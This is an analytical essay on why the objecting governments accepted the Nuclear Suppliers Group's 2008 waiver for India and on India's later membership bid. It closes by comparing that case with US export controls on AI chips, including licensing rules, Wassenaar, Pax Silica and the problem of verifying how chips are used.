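In 2008 those two paragraphs prohibited little. Suppliers were to "exercise restraint" and encourage buyers to accept plants with foreign or multinational involvement instead of purely national ones. Buyers of enrichment technology were to agree not to enrich uranium above 20 per cent without the supplier's consent. A supplier that met these terms could sell to India. American companies had less freedom because, according to Squassoni, US law allowed such exports to India only for certain multinational or jointly run projects.

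Assurances about members' intentions were meant to close the gap. Ireland told the meeting that it understood from consultations with other governments that no member "currently intends to transfer to India any facilities, equipment, materials or technology" for enrichment or reprocessing. Kimball reported that the United States confirmed these assurances during the meeting. They described what governments intended in September 2008, so a government could later change its mind without breaking its word.

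The critics also expected the group to adopt its proposed general rule limiting such sales to parties to the NPT, and the US Congress pressed for it. Senator Russell Feingold wanted to delay the bilateral agreement until the NSG had adopted the rule, but the Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected his amendment by 15 votes to 4. According to the Arms Control Association, Condoleezza Rice promised Howard Berman, the chairman of the House committee, that the American government would make the rule its "highest priority" at an NSG meeting in November, in exchange for his help with a quick vote.

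The group did not adopt the rule until June 2011, at a meeting in the Netherlands, after what World Politics Review's *NSG's India Waiver Highlights Flawed U.S. Approach* described as seven years of debate and impasse. Under the new text, given in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011), suppliers should not authorise enrichment or reprocessing exports unless the buyer meets all six criteria. The first requires the buyer to belong to the NPT and comply fully with it. The others include a clean record with the IAEA, adherence to the NSG's guidelines, and an agreement with the supplier that provides for permanent safeguards.

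Another clause requires the buyer to have an Additional Protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material. India could not meet that requirement either, because its military plants were closed to inspectors. The clause accepts a regional inspection arrangement until the buyer has an Additional Protocol. Argentina and Brazil have such an arrangement, so this alternative probably made it easier for them to accept the kind of rule they had been resisting in 2008.

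The Indian press and opposition parties called the change a reversal of the waiver. The foreign minister, S.M. Krishna, answered them in the lower house of parliament on 10 August 2011 and called the 2008 decision the "basis and overarching framework" for India's dealings with the NSG, according to Business Line's *NSG exemption norms guide India’s civil nuclear ties* (2011). He argued that the members had granted the exemption "knowing full well" that India had not signed the NPT (The Hindu, 2011). He said India would accept no preconditions for buying the technology and would not join the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state. He also played down the loss, saying India already had "full mastery" of the fuel cycle.

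Krishna had a fair point about the purpose of the waiver. The members had suspended one rule that India could not meet without giving up its weapons, and three years later they adopted another such rule for the most sensitive part of the trade. But the wording of the waiver did not support him. India had accepted a text that left these sensitive exports subject to paragraphs 6 and 7 and required sales to satisfy the guidelines as revised. Krishna told parliament that the members had agreed to transfer all technologies consistent with their national laws, but under paragraph 3 they "may" transfer goods and technology and do not have to.

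The main suppliers reassured India without promising to sell it anything. The United States and France said the new rule did "not detract" from the 2008 exemption, and France added that future guidelines would not either. Russia said the rule did not affect the decision to resume cooperation. These statements are as compatible with India's view that it could still buy the technology as with the view that the exemption had never guaranteed such sales and was therefore not weakened when the group restricted them.

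Krishna described the 2008 exemption as involving "reciprocal commitments and actions by both sides", and said that India's partners must fully honour theirs. The word "voluntarily" in the waiver was meant to keep India's promises from looking like obligations to the group. But if the commitments were reciprocal, a supplier could use Krishna's argument after an Indian nuclear test to claim that India had broken its commitments and released the supplier from its own.

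## Why no government used its veto

Any one of the 45 members could have stopped the waiver, and the objecting governments knew it. In May 2006 an Irish member of parliament reminded a minister that Ireland could block the agreement because the NSG decided by consensus (Oireachtas, 2006). After the decision, Michael D. Higgins complained that the government had given up a "blocking vote" while parliament was in recess, O'Halloran reported in *'Stealth' used to pass nuclear agreement*.

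Scholars have paid more attention to Washington and New Delhi than to the governments that gave way. In a 2014 book, Mistry explains the course of the deal mainly through domestic politics. Warburg, who interviewed participants, concentrates on the campaign to win over Congress. Bano (2013), in *India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) Membership*, deals directly with the bargaining inside the group, but she relies heavily on the same newspaper interviews with unnamed diplomats, so her study does not independently confirm them. More direct evidence comes from the Dutch foreign minister, who wrote to his parliament three days after the waiver, and from Irish officials, who explained their decision anonymously to the Irish Times a month after it.

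### Fear of being the last objector

The Irish officials said they had feared isolation. "Ireland never considered going it alone," one of them said, adding that once the number of objectors fell below a certain point, the position "was not sustainable". Austrian diplomats had told the Irish that Austria's position was weakening because three objectors were too few and "we're too exposed politically". New Zealand gave similar signals.

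If this was the main reason, governments should have held out while others did too, and given way in quick succession once they lost that support. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand followed this pattern, all giving way within nine hours of Switzerland's agreement. On 11 August, an unnamed nuclear expert had predicted in an Austrian newspaper, quoted by Bano, that Austria would grumble until the eleventh hour but "never block the NSG alone". A government that was ready to veto the waiver alone would be evidence against this explanation, but nobody has identified one.

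This explanation fits the Netherlands and Norway less well. They gave way first, on Friday evening, while the other four were still objecting with quiet help from China.

A single veto was enough, so three governments could have blocked the waiver just as six could. But each of the three had to guess whether the other two would still object the next morning, and Austria had told Ireland that it might not. A formal agreement to hold out together might have helped, but Ireland could not even count on the European Union for support. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs told parliament that opinions were too far apart for a common European position, with France and Britain actively supporting the deal from the start.

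### The price of a veto

Being the only government to object mattered because India and the United States would know whom to blame. A government that feared the consequences would probably have given way after pressure on its leaders, even if its disarmament officials were still unhappy with the text.

On 5 September Ireland's taoiseach, Brian Cowen, received a telephone call from the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, and a letter from the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy. Both said that the deal made economic sense and was good energy policy, and that the West needed good relations with India. Sarkozy added that 25 of the European Union's 27 members supported it. Austria, Ireland and the Netherlands were still objecting that day, so he had either counted the Dutch as supporters before they announced their decision or exaggerated slightly. Bush telephoned Cowen that afternoon, which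 answers the question Higgins later asked in parliament.

An Irish source told the Irish Times that Bush's call was friendly, with "no raised voices and no threats", and that he did not mention any effect on relations with the United States. *US Arm Twisting Wins India a Nuclear Waiver* (Bidwai, 2008) quotes Daryl Kimball, the waiver's most persistent critic, as saying that Bush's team appeared to have used "nasty threats, misinformation about positions, and intimidation". Kimball was not on the calls and presented this as an inference. The Irish source knew more, but only about one call, and had some reason to deny that Ireland had been bullied.

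Bush did not need to threaten governments if they could work out for themselves what they might lose by using their veto. Another Irish source said that Ireland could not disregard the prospect of Indian investment, and spoke of an "overall sense that the world order is changing". In *Vragen van de leden Van Bommel en Van Velzen* (2008), two Dutch members of parliament asked whether Bush had contacted their prime minister and what he had wanted. The foreign minister replied only that he and the prime minister had spoken several times with their American, Indian and European colleagues.

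It is harder to say how much a veto would have harmed a country's relations with India. Australia refused to sell uranium to India until 2011, and India gave no sign of trying to punish it, according to The Strategist's *Why New Zealand should back India's bid* (2022). Indian officials made clear that the ban was holding back closer relations. But Australia had withheld only its own uranium, while a veto in Vienna would have stopped every other supplier too. The case suggests that the smaller states may have overestimated the danger, but they had to decide without knowing how India would react.

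### Concessions they could defend at home

In its letter, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs judged the net result positive, despite the missing conditions, because the text linked the waiver to India's statement of 5 September. The Dutch and Norwegians stopped objecting on the evening they got that link, so in their case the concession explains the timing better than isolation does.

Bano also gives weight to concessions. She writes that the critics were persuaded by two informal assurances, by the national statements that governments put into the group's records, and by American diplomacy. In 2013 she wrote that, under the assurances, members would consider India's compliance before trading with it, but in The Diplomat in 2015 she wrote that trade would end if India carried out a nuclear test. The earlier version is more likely to be correct because it matches what a European diplomat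 told Varadarajan the day after the decision.

Concessions had persuaded other governments, but probably not the last three, which gave way between Friday night and Saturday morning. No account of the negotiation mentions a change to the text after the drafting groups stopped at about 1:30 a.m. Phil Goff, New Zealand's disarmament minister, had wanted an exemption with a "net positive benefit for non-proliferation", according to his statement carried by Scoop. By Friday night he knew roughly what New Zealand would get, and his government was still holding out. He could cite the concessions afterwards, but they do not explain why New Zealand changed its mind overnight.

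Ireland's government faced little domestic pressure to win a concession. According to the Irish Times, Higgins was the only public representative to raise the issue, and one official called the lack of debate "astonishing". Indian diplomats in Dublin noticed it too, and their colleagues in New Delhi later asked the Irish embassy why its government had described the waiver as a "grave political matter" when it had received so little attention. If India knew this before the vote, it had less reason to believe that Irish politics made compromise impossible.

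### Trade, and the fear of a broken group

Commercial interest explains the behavior of the waiver's supporters better than that of its critics. The arms-control blogger Jeffrey Lewis said the decision was good for the French and Russian reactor companies AREVA and Atomstroyexport, but he doubted that the American company Westinghouse would do as well. Bano argues that Australia, Canada, Germany and Japan backed the waiver partly because they did not want India to pass over their companies when awarding contracts.

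If the prospect of nuclear sales explained why the six gave way, those with nuclear goods to sell should have given way first. The Netherlands, which had an enrichment industry, did. But it had spent two weeks asking for a ban on selling India enrichment technology, which a government trying to win that business would be unlikely to do. Ireland and New Zealand had no reactors to sell. General trade and investment with India mattered to Ireland, but harm to those was one of the wider risks of a veto.

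Squassoni, a former State Department official, thought approval was "in some respects" inevitable. She doubted that smaller countries could object for long when the United States, France and Russia expected large benefits. A stronger version of this argument is that the large suppliers would have traded with India despite a veto, breaking the group. The objectors would then have suffered the consequences of a veto and gained nothing.

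The Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt came close to this argument in 2005, when he expected "market forces" to lead others to follow the Americans. Russia had also shown at Tarapur that it would ignore complaints. But the Irish officials did not give this as a reason for yielding, and it does not appear in the Dutch letter or Goff's statement. American law also required a consensus in the NSG before Congress could approve the bilateral agreement, so the United States could not simply have gone ahead without one. Bidwai notes that India was running short of uranium in 2008, which would have been unlikely if the large suppliers had been willing to ignore the rule. Without a waiver, Russia might have stretched the exceptions again, but there is little evidence that a general breakdown was close or that the six expected one.

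### Whether India deserved an exception

Some of the objectors accepted part of the case for treating India differently. Goff said that India had not passed weapons technology to other countries and that inspections of its civil plants were a benefit. Micheál Martin, Ireland's foreign minister, told parliament that the number of Indian reactors under safeguards would rise from six to 14 and that all future civil reactors would be covered, according to The Irish Times. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734* (2008) also gives India's energy needs as one of the members' reasons for the decision.

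Governments that believed this would be expected to argue about the waiver's terms while accepting that India would get one, and to refuse to offer the same to Pakistan. The six did both. Bano concludes that no member opposed the waiver outright, but in private at least one did not want it at all. An Irish source told the Irish Times, "Our strong preference was that this deal would not happen." Varadarajan's European diplomat, whose government joined the consensus "very reluctantly", said, "I wouldn't say we're happy."

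The six governments may therefore have asked for amendments in August, instead of refusing, because they believed India was a special case. That belief cannot explain why they dropped their main demand in September, since India's record and energy needs had not changed.

Germany's decision to keep the meeting open until Saturday may also have mattered, because it left the last three objectors to choose between consent and an open veto. Kimball told Bidwai that a less biased chair would have ended the meeting on Friday night, when the members clearly still disagreed. The objectors could then have gone home without accepting or vetoing the waiver, as they had in August. Before the first meeting, Squassoni (2008), in *All Eyes on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, had recommended a delay because she thought a forced decision could damage the group's habit of consensus. But another delay might have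 ended the deal's chances under Bush, and India and the Americans would probably have treated it as a refusal.

The evidence suggests that governments held back for different combinations of reasons. The Netherlands and Norway settled for a concession they had helped to write. Switzerland's reasons for joining them that night are poorly documented, but its diplomats had indicated in July that relations with India and the United States would weigh heavily. Once these three had dropped their opposition, Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were left with less support, and none of them wanted to face the consequences of a veto alone.

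### India's application for membership

India's later attempt to join the NSG can be compared with the waiver because both required consensus. The United States announced its support for India's membership in November 2010. The group's list of factors for admitting a new member includes membership of the NPT or an equivalent treaty, and India belonged to neither. In a May 2011 paper, the United States suggested either rewriting the list to fit India or treating the factors as considerations that members could set aside. It preferred the second option, according to Bano. The members discussed India in 2012 and 2013 without agreeing. Britain circulated a paper in India's favour in 2013, China called for equal treatment of countries in the region, and Ireland, the Netherlands and Switzerland raised concerns.

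India formally applied to join the group in 2016, and Pakistan applied after it. On 6 June the Swiss president, Johann Schneider-Ammann, assured Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, of Switzerland's support. The members met in Seoul on 23 and 24 June and did not admit India. They could not even agree to discuss the application, as a Swiss foreign ministry spokesman said in Swissinfo's *Switzerland backs India for nuclear exporting club*.

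Indian media accused Switzerland of breaking its promise. The spokesman denied any change and said Switzerland still supported India while seeking a consensus on "the remaining open questions", meaning how to treat countries outside the NPT. But an analysis by the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, lists Switzerland with Austria, Brazil and Ireland among the countries whose opposition India had underestimated. Both accounts may be right, because Switzerland could have supported India's membership in principle while wanting the group to agree on general criteria first, which in practice would have delayed India's admission indefinitely.

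Four things had changed since 2008, and one was how hard the United States pushed. According to Jaishankar (2009), Bush, Rice and the national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, met in late July 2008 and agreed on an all-out push for the waiver. Bano wrote in The Diplomat in 2015 that the Obama administration supported India's membership but felt no urgency. It wanted India to persuade the holdouts, while India expected the Americans to do it, as they had in 2008. *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, a Pakistani commentary in The News, argued after the Seoul meeting that Washington had less leverage than in 2008.

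China also behaved differently in 2016, when it led the opposition openly despite what the Stimson Center describes as a long history of avoiding diplomatic isolation. In 2008 it had worked behind the smaller states and agreed before the last of them did. Bano predicted in 2013 that China would be unlikely to block India once the like-minded states had agreed, but they have not, so her prediction remains untested. In 2019 China said that India must first sign the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would require it to give up its nuclear weapons.

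With China leading the opposition to India's membership, a small state no longer had to fear being the last objector. The Strategist complains that New Zealand's opposition gives China "political cover", but China also gives New Zealand cover. India can hardly blame New Zealand or Ireland for keeping it out when China would do so anyway. This is the best support in the later record for the Irish officials' explanation of 2008. It is not conclusive, because Ireland and Austria might have resisted membership more firmly than the waiver even without China.

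There was also no longer a deadline. Obama was in his last year in office, as Bush had been in 2008, but no bilateral agreement depended on the group's decision. Members could leave India's application pending without wrecking a deal, so objectors did not have to choose between approving it and openly breaking with India.

Finally, a seat in the group would let India veto changes to the guidelines, Pakistan's admission, and presumably any attempt to remove India itself. A government that regretted the waiver could stop its own exports to India, but it could not take back India's vote once India was a member. India also had less to lose if it was refused a seat, because it could already buy reactors and fuel. Some Indian strategists quoted by Bano thought membership had only "symbolic value" and was not worth new limits on the weapons programme.

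Because all four changed together, one comparison cannot show which mattered most. The group had also changed. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) points out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear exports throughout the Cold War, but that the group now had 48 members and a very different political setting.

India was still outside the group in January 2026, when CAPSS (2026), an Indian research institute, named Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, Switzerland and China as the main obstacles to its joining. The institute counted the United States, Russia, France and Britain among India's supporters. In 2022, The Strategist had listed New Zealand, Ireland, Austria and China as opponents. Governments do not publish their positions in the group, and Switzerland had denied opposing India, so the lists of opponents are uncertain except for China, Austria and Ireland, which appear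 in both.

### What the waiver did to the group's authority

Kimball called the waiver "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions" on the day the members adopted it, and said it would undermine the value of the NSG. Squassoni called it a serious blow to the wider regime. She argued that India had gained many of the rights of a nuclear-weapon state without the treaty's responsibilities. She expected India to exploit the suppliers' differences, because they had been unable to agree publicly on what would follow a test. Before the meeting, she had warned that an unconditional exception would change the standard itself.

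Supporters of the waiver believed that India would keep its weapons whatever the group did. The American position, as The Strategist summarises it, was that inspecting most of India's reactors was therefore better than inspecting a few. India had also promised to follow export rules it had long denounced as discriminatory, and Bano reports that it later updated its list of controlled nuclear goods to the group's standards.

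The reactor numbers support both sides. Fourteen of India's 22 operating or planned reactors were to come under safeguards, which left eight outside. A study for the International Panel on Fissile Materials, cited by Bidwai, estimated that those eight could produce enough plutonium for as many as 40 Nagasaki-type bombs a year, though India did not necessarily intend to use them that way.

Some of the critics' predictions have not come true. Kimball thought the waiver would make it nearly impossible to win support for strengthening the NPT at the treaty's 2010 review conference. But Bano notes that the conference reaffirmed full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply. The following year the NSG adopted its stricter rule on enrichment and reprocessing over India's objections. The waiver also still applies only to India. ORF (2017), a New Delhi research institute, counts this among India's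 main gains, because NSG members had separated India from Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

These developments show that the group could still make and defend rules after 2008, but they do not resolve Goff's complaint of a double standard. The long refusal to admit India may even have made the inconsistency plainer, because the members treat India's absence from the NPT as a reason to deny it membership, though they have allowed reactor sales to it since 2008.

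## How far the case applies to export controls on AI chips

The United States makes most of the decisions about who may buy AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. It acts alone under its own export law, and Nvidia, the leading supplier, is an American company. No group like the NSG decides who may buy the chips, so a country that wants the best ones has to persuade one government rather than the 45 that India had to persuade.

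### The American licensing rules

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the export licences. By the autumn of 2026, exporters needed a licence to ship these chips to about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other restricted countries, wherever the company operated. But Chinese companies could still rent the use of these chips in data centres in Southeast Asia.

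BIS released a rule targeting this practice on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from the restricted countries. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the data centre will not provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows. Chips already installed abroad can also require a new authorisation if their use changes, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

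The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. BIS considers these five countries more likely than others to let chips reach China. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). If a government tolerates evasion, BIS may also impose import restrictions or lower the country's export status, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

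No foreign government had a vote on the rule, but American officials disagreed about it. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which the law firm WilmerHale took as evidence of a split within the administration. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also questions whether BIS has the legal power to regulate the renting of computing capacity. BIS had supported a bill to give it that power, which the House of Representatives has passed but which is not yet law. Other bills would let Congress review licences for advanced chip sales to China, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

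### Wassenaar and the proposals for a new group

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, has the most relevant remit of any existing group. Like the NSG, it is informal and works by consensus, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute. Russia is one of its 42 members. Since 2022, Russia has often vetoed controls on technologies relevant to its armed forces, according to *Export Controls Beyond Security*. The members agreed on no significant additions to their control list in 2023 or 2024, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Are new US export controls rules on chips and other critical tech* reports. The other members cannot easily expel Russia, which would not vote for its own removal, as an analysis summarised by WorldECR (2024) points out.

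Wassenaar's members admitted India under the consensus rule in December 2017, with support from Russia, the United States, France and Germany, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Wassenaar Arrangement*. China belongs to the NSG but not to Wassenaar, which supports the view that Chinese opposition has been the main obstacle to India's NSG membership, although the two groups also have different admission criteria. In February 2026, The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* discussed whether China might apply. As a member, China could veto any attempt to add the chips that the United States wants to keep from it to the group's control list.

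Governments have responded by coordinating outside the group. On 6 September 2024, BIS introduced a framework for controls shared with like-minded countries, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. A year later, the European Commission added advanced computing circuits and chipmaking equipment to the EU's own control list, along with other items that Russia had blocked, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025).

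This coordination matters because the United States does not control the whole supply chain. TSMC manufactures the H200 in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits. Belfield (2025) observes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the American controls rely on cooperation from Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, allies can generally restrict advanced chips and equipment without a decision by Wassenaar, but they often lack equivalents of American tools such as the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies. CSIS adds that some of the differences between allied and American controls come from a lack of will or enforcement capacity.

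Several writers have proposed a new group. Wolf and Weinstein argue in *Authority for Plurilateral Controls and a Multilateral Export Control Regime Are Needed* that a core group of allies should create one, partly because Russia can block decisions in the existing groups. Wolf made the case to a Senate committee in February 2023. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", which he compares to the NPT. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests a body under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations that would set technical thresholds and classify buyers.

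These proposals come from researchers and lawyers, and no government appears to have formally proposed a suppliers' group for AI chips. The last one draws on Wassenaar, but a body that also copied Wassenaar's consensus rule would be open to the same kind of obstruction. A small group of allies could leave Russia out, but if it worked by consensus, a single member could still block the repeal of an exception, as one could with the Indian waiver.

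### How outsiders gained and lost access

The Biden administration came closest to a general rule on access. On 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, it announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers. The rule exempted some allies and did not require a licence for small orders, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). It would have limited purchases by other countries, including India.

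Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. BIS did not formally rescind the rule, including its tiers, until November 2026, although the 2025 announcement is often described as its withdrawal. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). India escaped the limits without having to persuade a group of suppliers, because a new American administration abandoned the policy. But India received no lasting exemption, and another administration could restore the limits.

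The Gulf states have obtained chips on individual terms. The United States required Saudi Arabia to give government assurances before it could buy advanced chips, according to the Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis. A draft rule they saw in early 2026 would have asked for similar assurances for any foreign company wanting up to 100,000 chips, and might have required visits by American officials to installations of up to 200,000. These assurances would have resembled those that NSG members require from buyers. BIS withdrew the draft before issuing it, according to an analysis published by Fudan University. For the United Arab Emirates, the November rule requires licences but exempts transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

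American policy on sales to China has changed more often. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and three months later it allowed them again (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, put this into effect by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

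The new policy limited shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number shipped to American customers for use in the United States, and it required buyers to screen for unauthorised remote users. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and eligible chips imported into the country on their way to China faced a 25 per cent tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

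China itself then limited the trade. It wanted its companies to use domestic processors, and in August it was admitting H200s only under its own case-by-case import licences. The United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By November about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong. On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. American policy still allowed the sales, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

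India has joined Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with the supply of chips, minerals and AI infrastructure. The group began without India at a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. India signed its declaration on 20 February 2026, after an initial trade agreement had improved relations with the United States, according to Hindustan Times' *An explainer on Pax Silica, which gets India and boxes out China* (2026). Ten more countries signed on 25 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

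Pax Silica is not a chip version of the NSG. Hindustan Times says that it coordinates export controls, but Free Press Journal's *What Is Pax Silica?* (2026) describes its declaration as non-binding. The areas of cooperation listed there range from mineral refining to data infrastructure and do not include a procedure for granting exemptions. Sources also disagree about membership. Free Press Journal counts the Netherlands as a member, while Singal's *Pax Silica membership positions India at the heart* (2026) lists it as taking part without having signed. Signing may help India obtain chips by improving its relations with Washington, but it does not give India a vote on American licences.

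### Comparing chips with nuclear goods

Writers on AI policy have cited the NSG as a precedent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) names it among the bodies that coordinate controls on materials for weapons of mass destruction, and argues that such controls have helped make catastrophes rare. It compares computing power to fissile material because the amount of either affects what its owner can do. Belfield also lists the NSG as an analogue, and calls the American chip controls the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime". The comparison helps explain why governments would restrict a scarce input. The Indian case concerns the narrower problem of how suppliers treat an important country that does not meet their rules.

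The greatest difference is who can refuse an exception. Bush needed the consent of 44 other governments for India's exception, whereas Trump could allow H200 sales to China without any other government's consent. Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands could make American restrictions less effective by declining to cooperate, but they have no formal way to stop an American exception. Nothing in the chip case therefore closely resembles the bargaining over the six states' conditions. Disputes within the American government are a closer parallel, since Congress attached conditions to the Indian deal in the Hyde Act and some of its members now want a say over chip licences.

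Because the United States acts alone, it can also reverse an exception quickly, which the NSG cannot. Buyers of American chips therefore have more reason to worry about a sudden change of policy, as the three-month halt in H20 sales showed. They also can't rely as much on a promise of continued supply, because the next administration could disregard it.

Supply is more concentrated for chips than it was for reactors. If the United States had refused to sell to India after the waiver, Russia or France could have taken its place. No other country currently offers a full substitute for Nvidia's best chips, so an American refusal has more effect. China's main alternative is to make its own, and James reports that domestic chips have already taken much of the Chinese market. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for selling on the grounds that keeping American companies out could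 help their Chinese competitors. Supporters of the Indian waiver similarly argued that isolation had not stopped India's weapons programme. But India was short of uranium in 2008 and wanted the trade, while China has been turning away chips that Washington was willing to sell.

A forbidden use of chips is also much harder to detect than a nuclear test. In 2008 nobody doubted that the NSG's members would know if India tested. With chips, the first dispute is likely to be over whether a forbidden use took place. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to The Indian Express, researchers have also found numerical patterns in Chinese AI models which suggest that the developers used Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. The researchers could look for these patterns only because the developers had released the models. The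 patterns alone would not show whether a company had smuggled the chips or rented them abroad, which the law treated differently before November 2026.

An automatic penalty like the one the six wanted would therefore be hard to apply to chips. Suppliers would first have to agree that a breach had occurred, and under the November threshold that would mean measuring how much computing power a customer had received, sometimes across several linked data centres.

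Inspection could supply some of that evidence, but no agency does for chips what the IAEA does for India's civil reactors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls depend on the ability to verify how a buyer uses chips and to detect their diversion through other countries, but provide neither. BIS relies largely on suppliers to collect information from data centres about their customers. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which would help officials find missing hardware.

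India's division of its plants was meant to separate permitted from forbidden uses. Even a complete count of the chips would not do this, because one data centre can serve a permitted customer in the morning and a forbidden one in the afternoon without moving any equipment. The November rule also exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online retailers, so an inspector would need to know both who the customer was and what it was computing. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes security features in the chips' firmware, their built-in software, as a further way to control the chips' distribution.

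Finally, chips **become obsolete** within a few years. The reactors at Tarapur needed imported fuel for decades, which gave suppliers lasting leverage over India. Chips need no such supply, so a supplier that stops selling them cannot quickly disable those it has already delivered. Its leverage comes from the buyer wanting newer models. By November 2026, the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Trump suggested that month that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were outdated, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

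An exception for a particular chip matters less each year as newer chips overtake it, so a mistaken exception does less harm than a mistaken permanent waiver for reactors. But the rules also need constant revision, which groups that decide by consensus do badly. The NSG took seven years to agree on its stricter rule for enrichment and reprocessing. At that pace, a chip group would still be debating limits on one generation of chips after its members had stopped making them.
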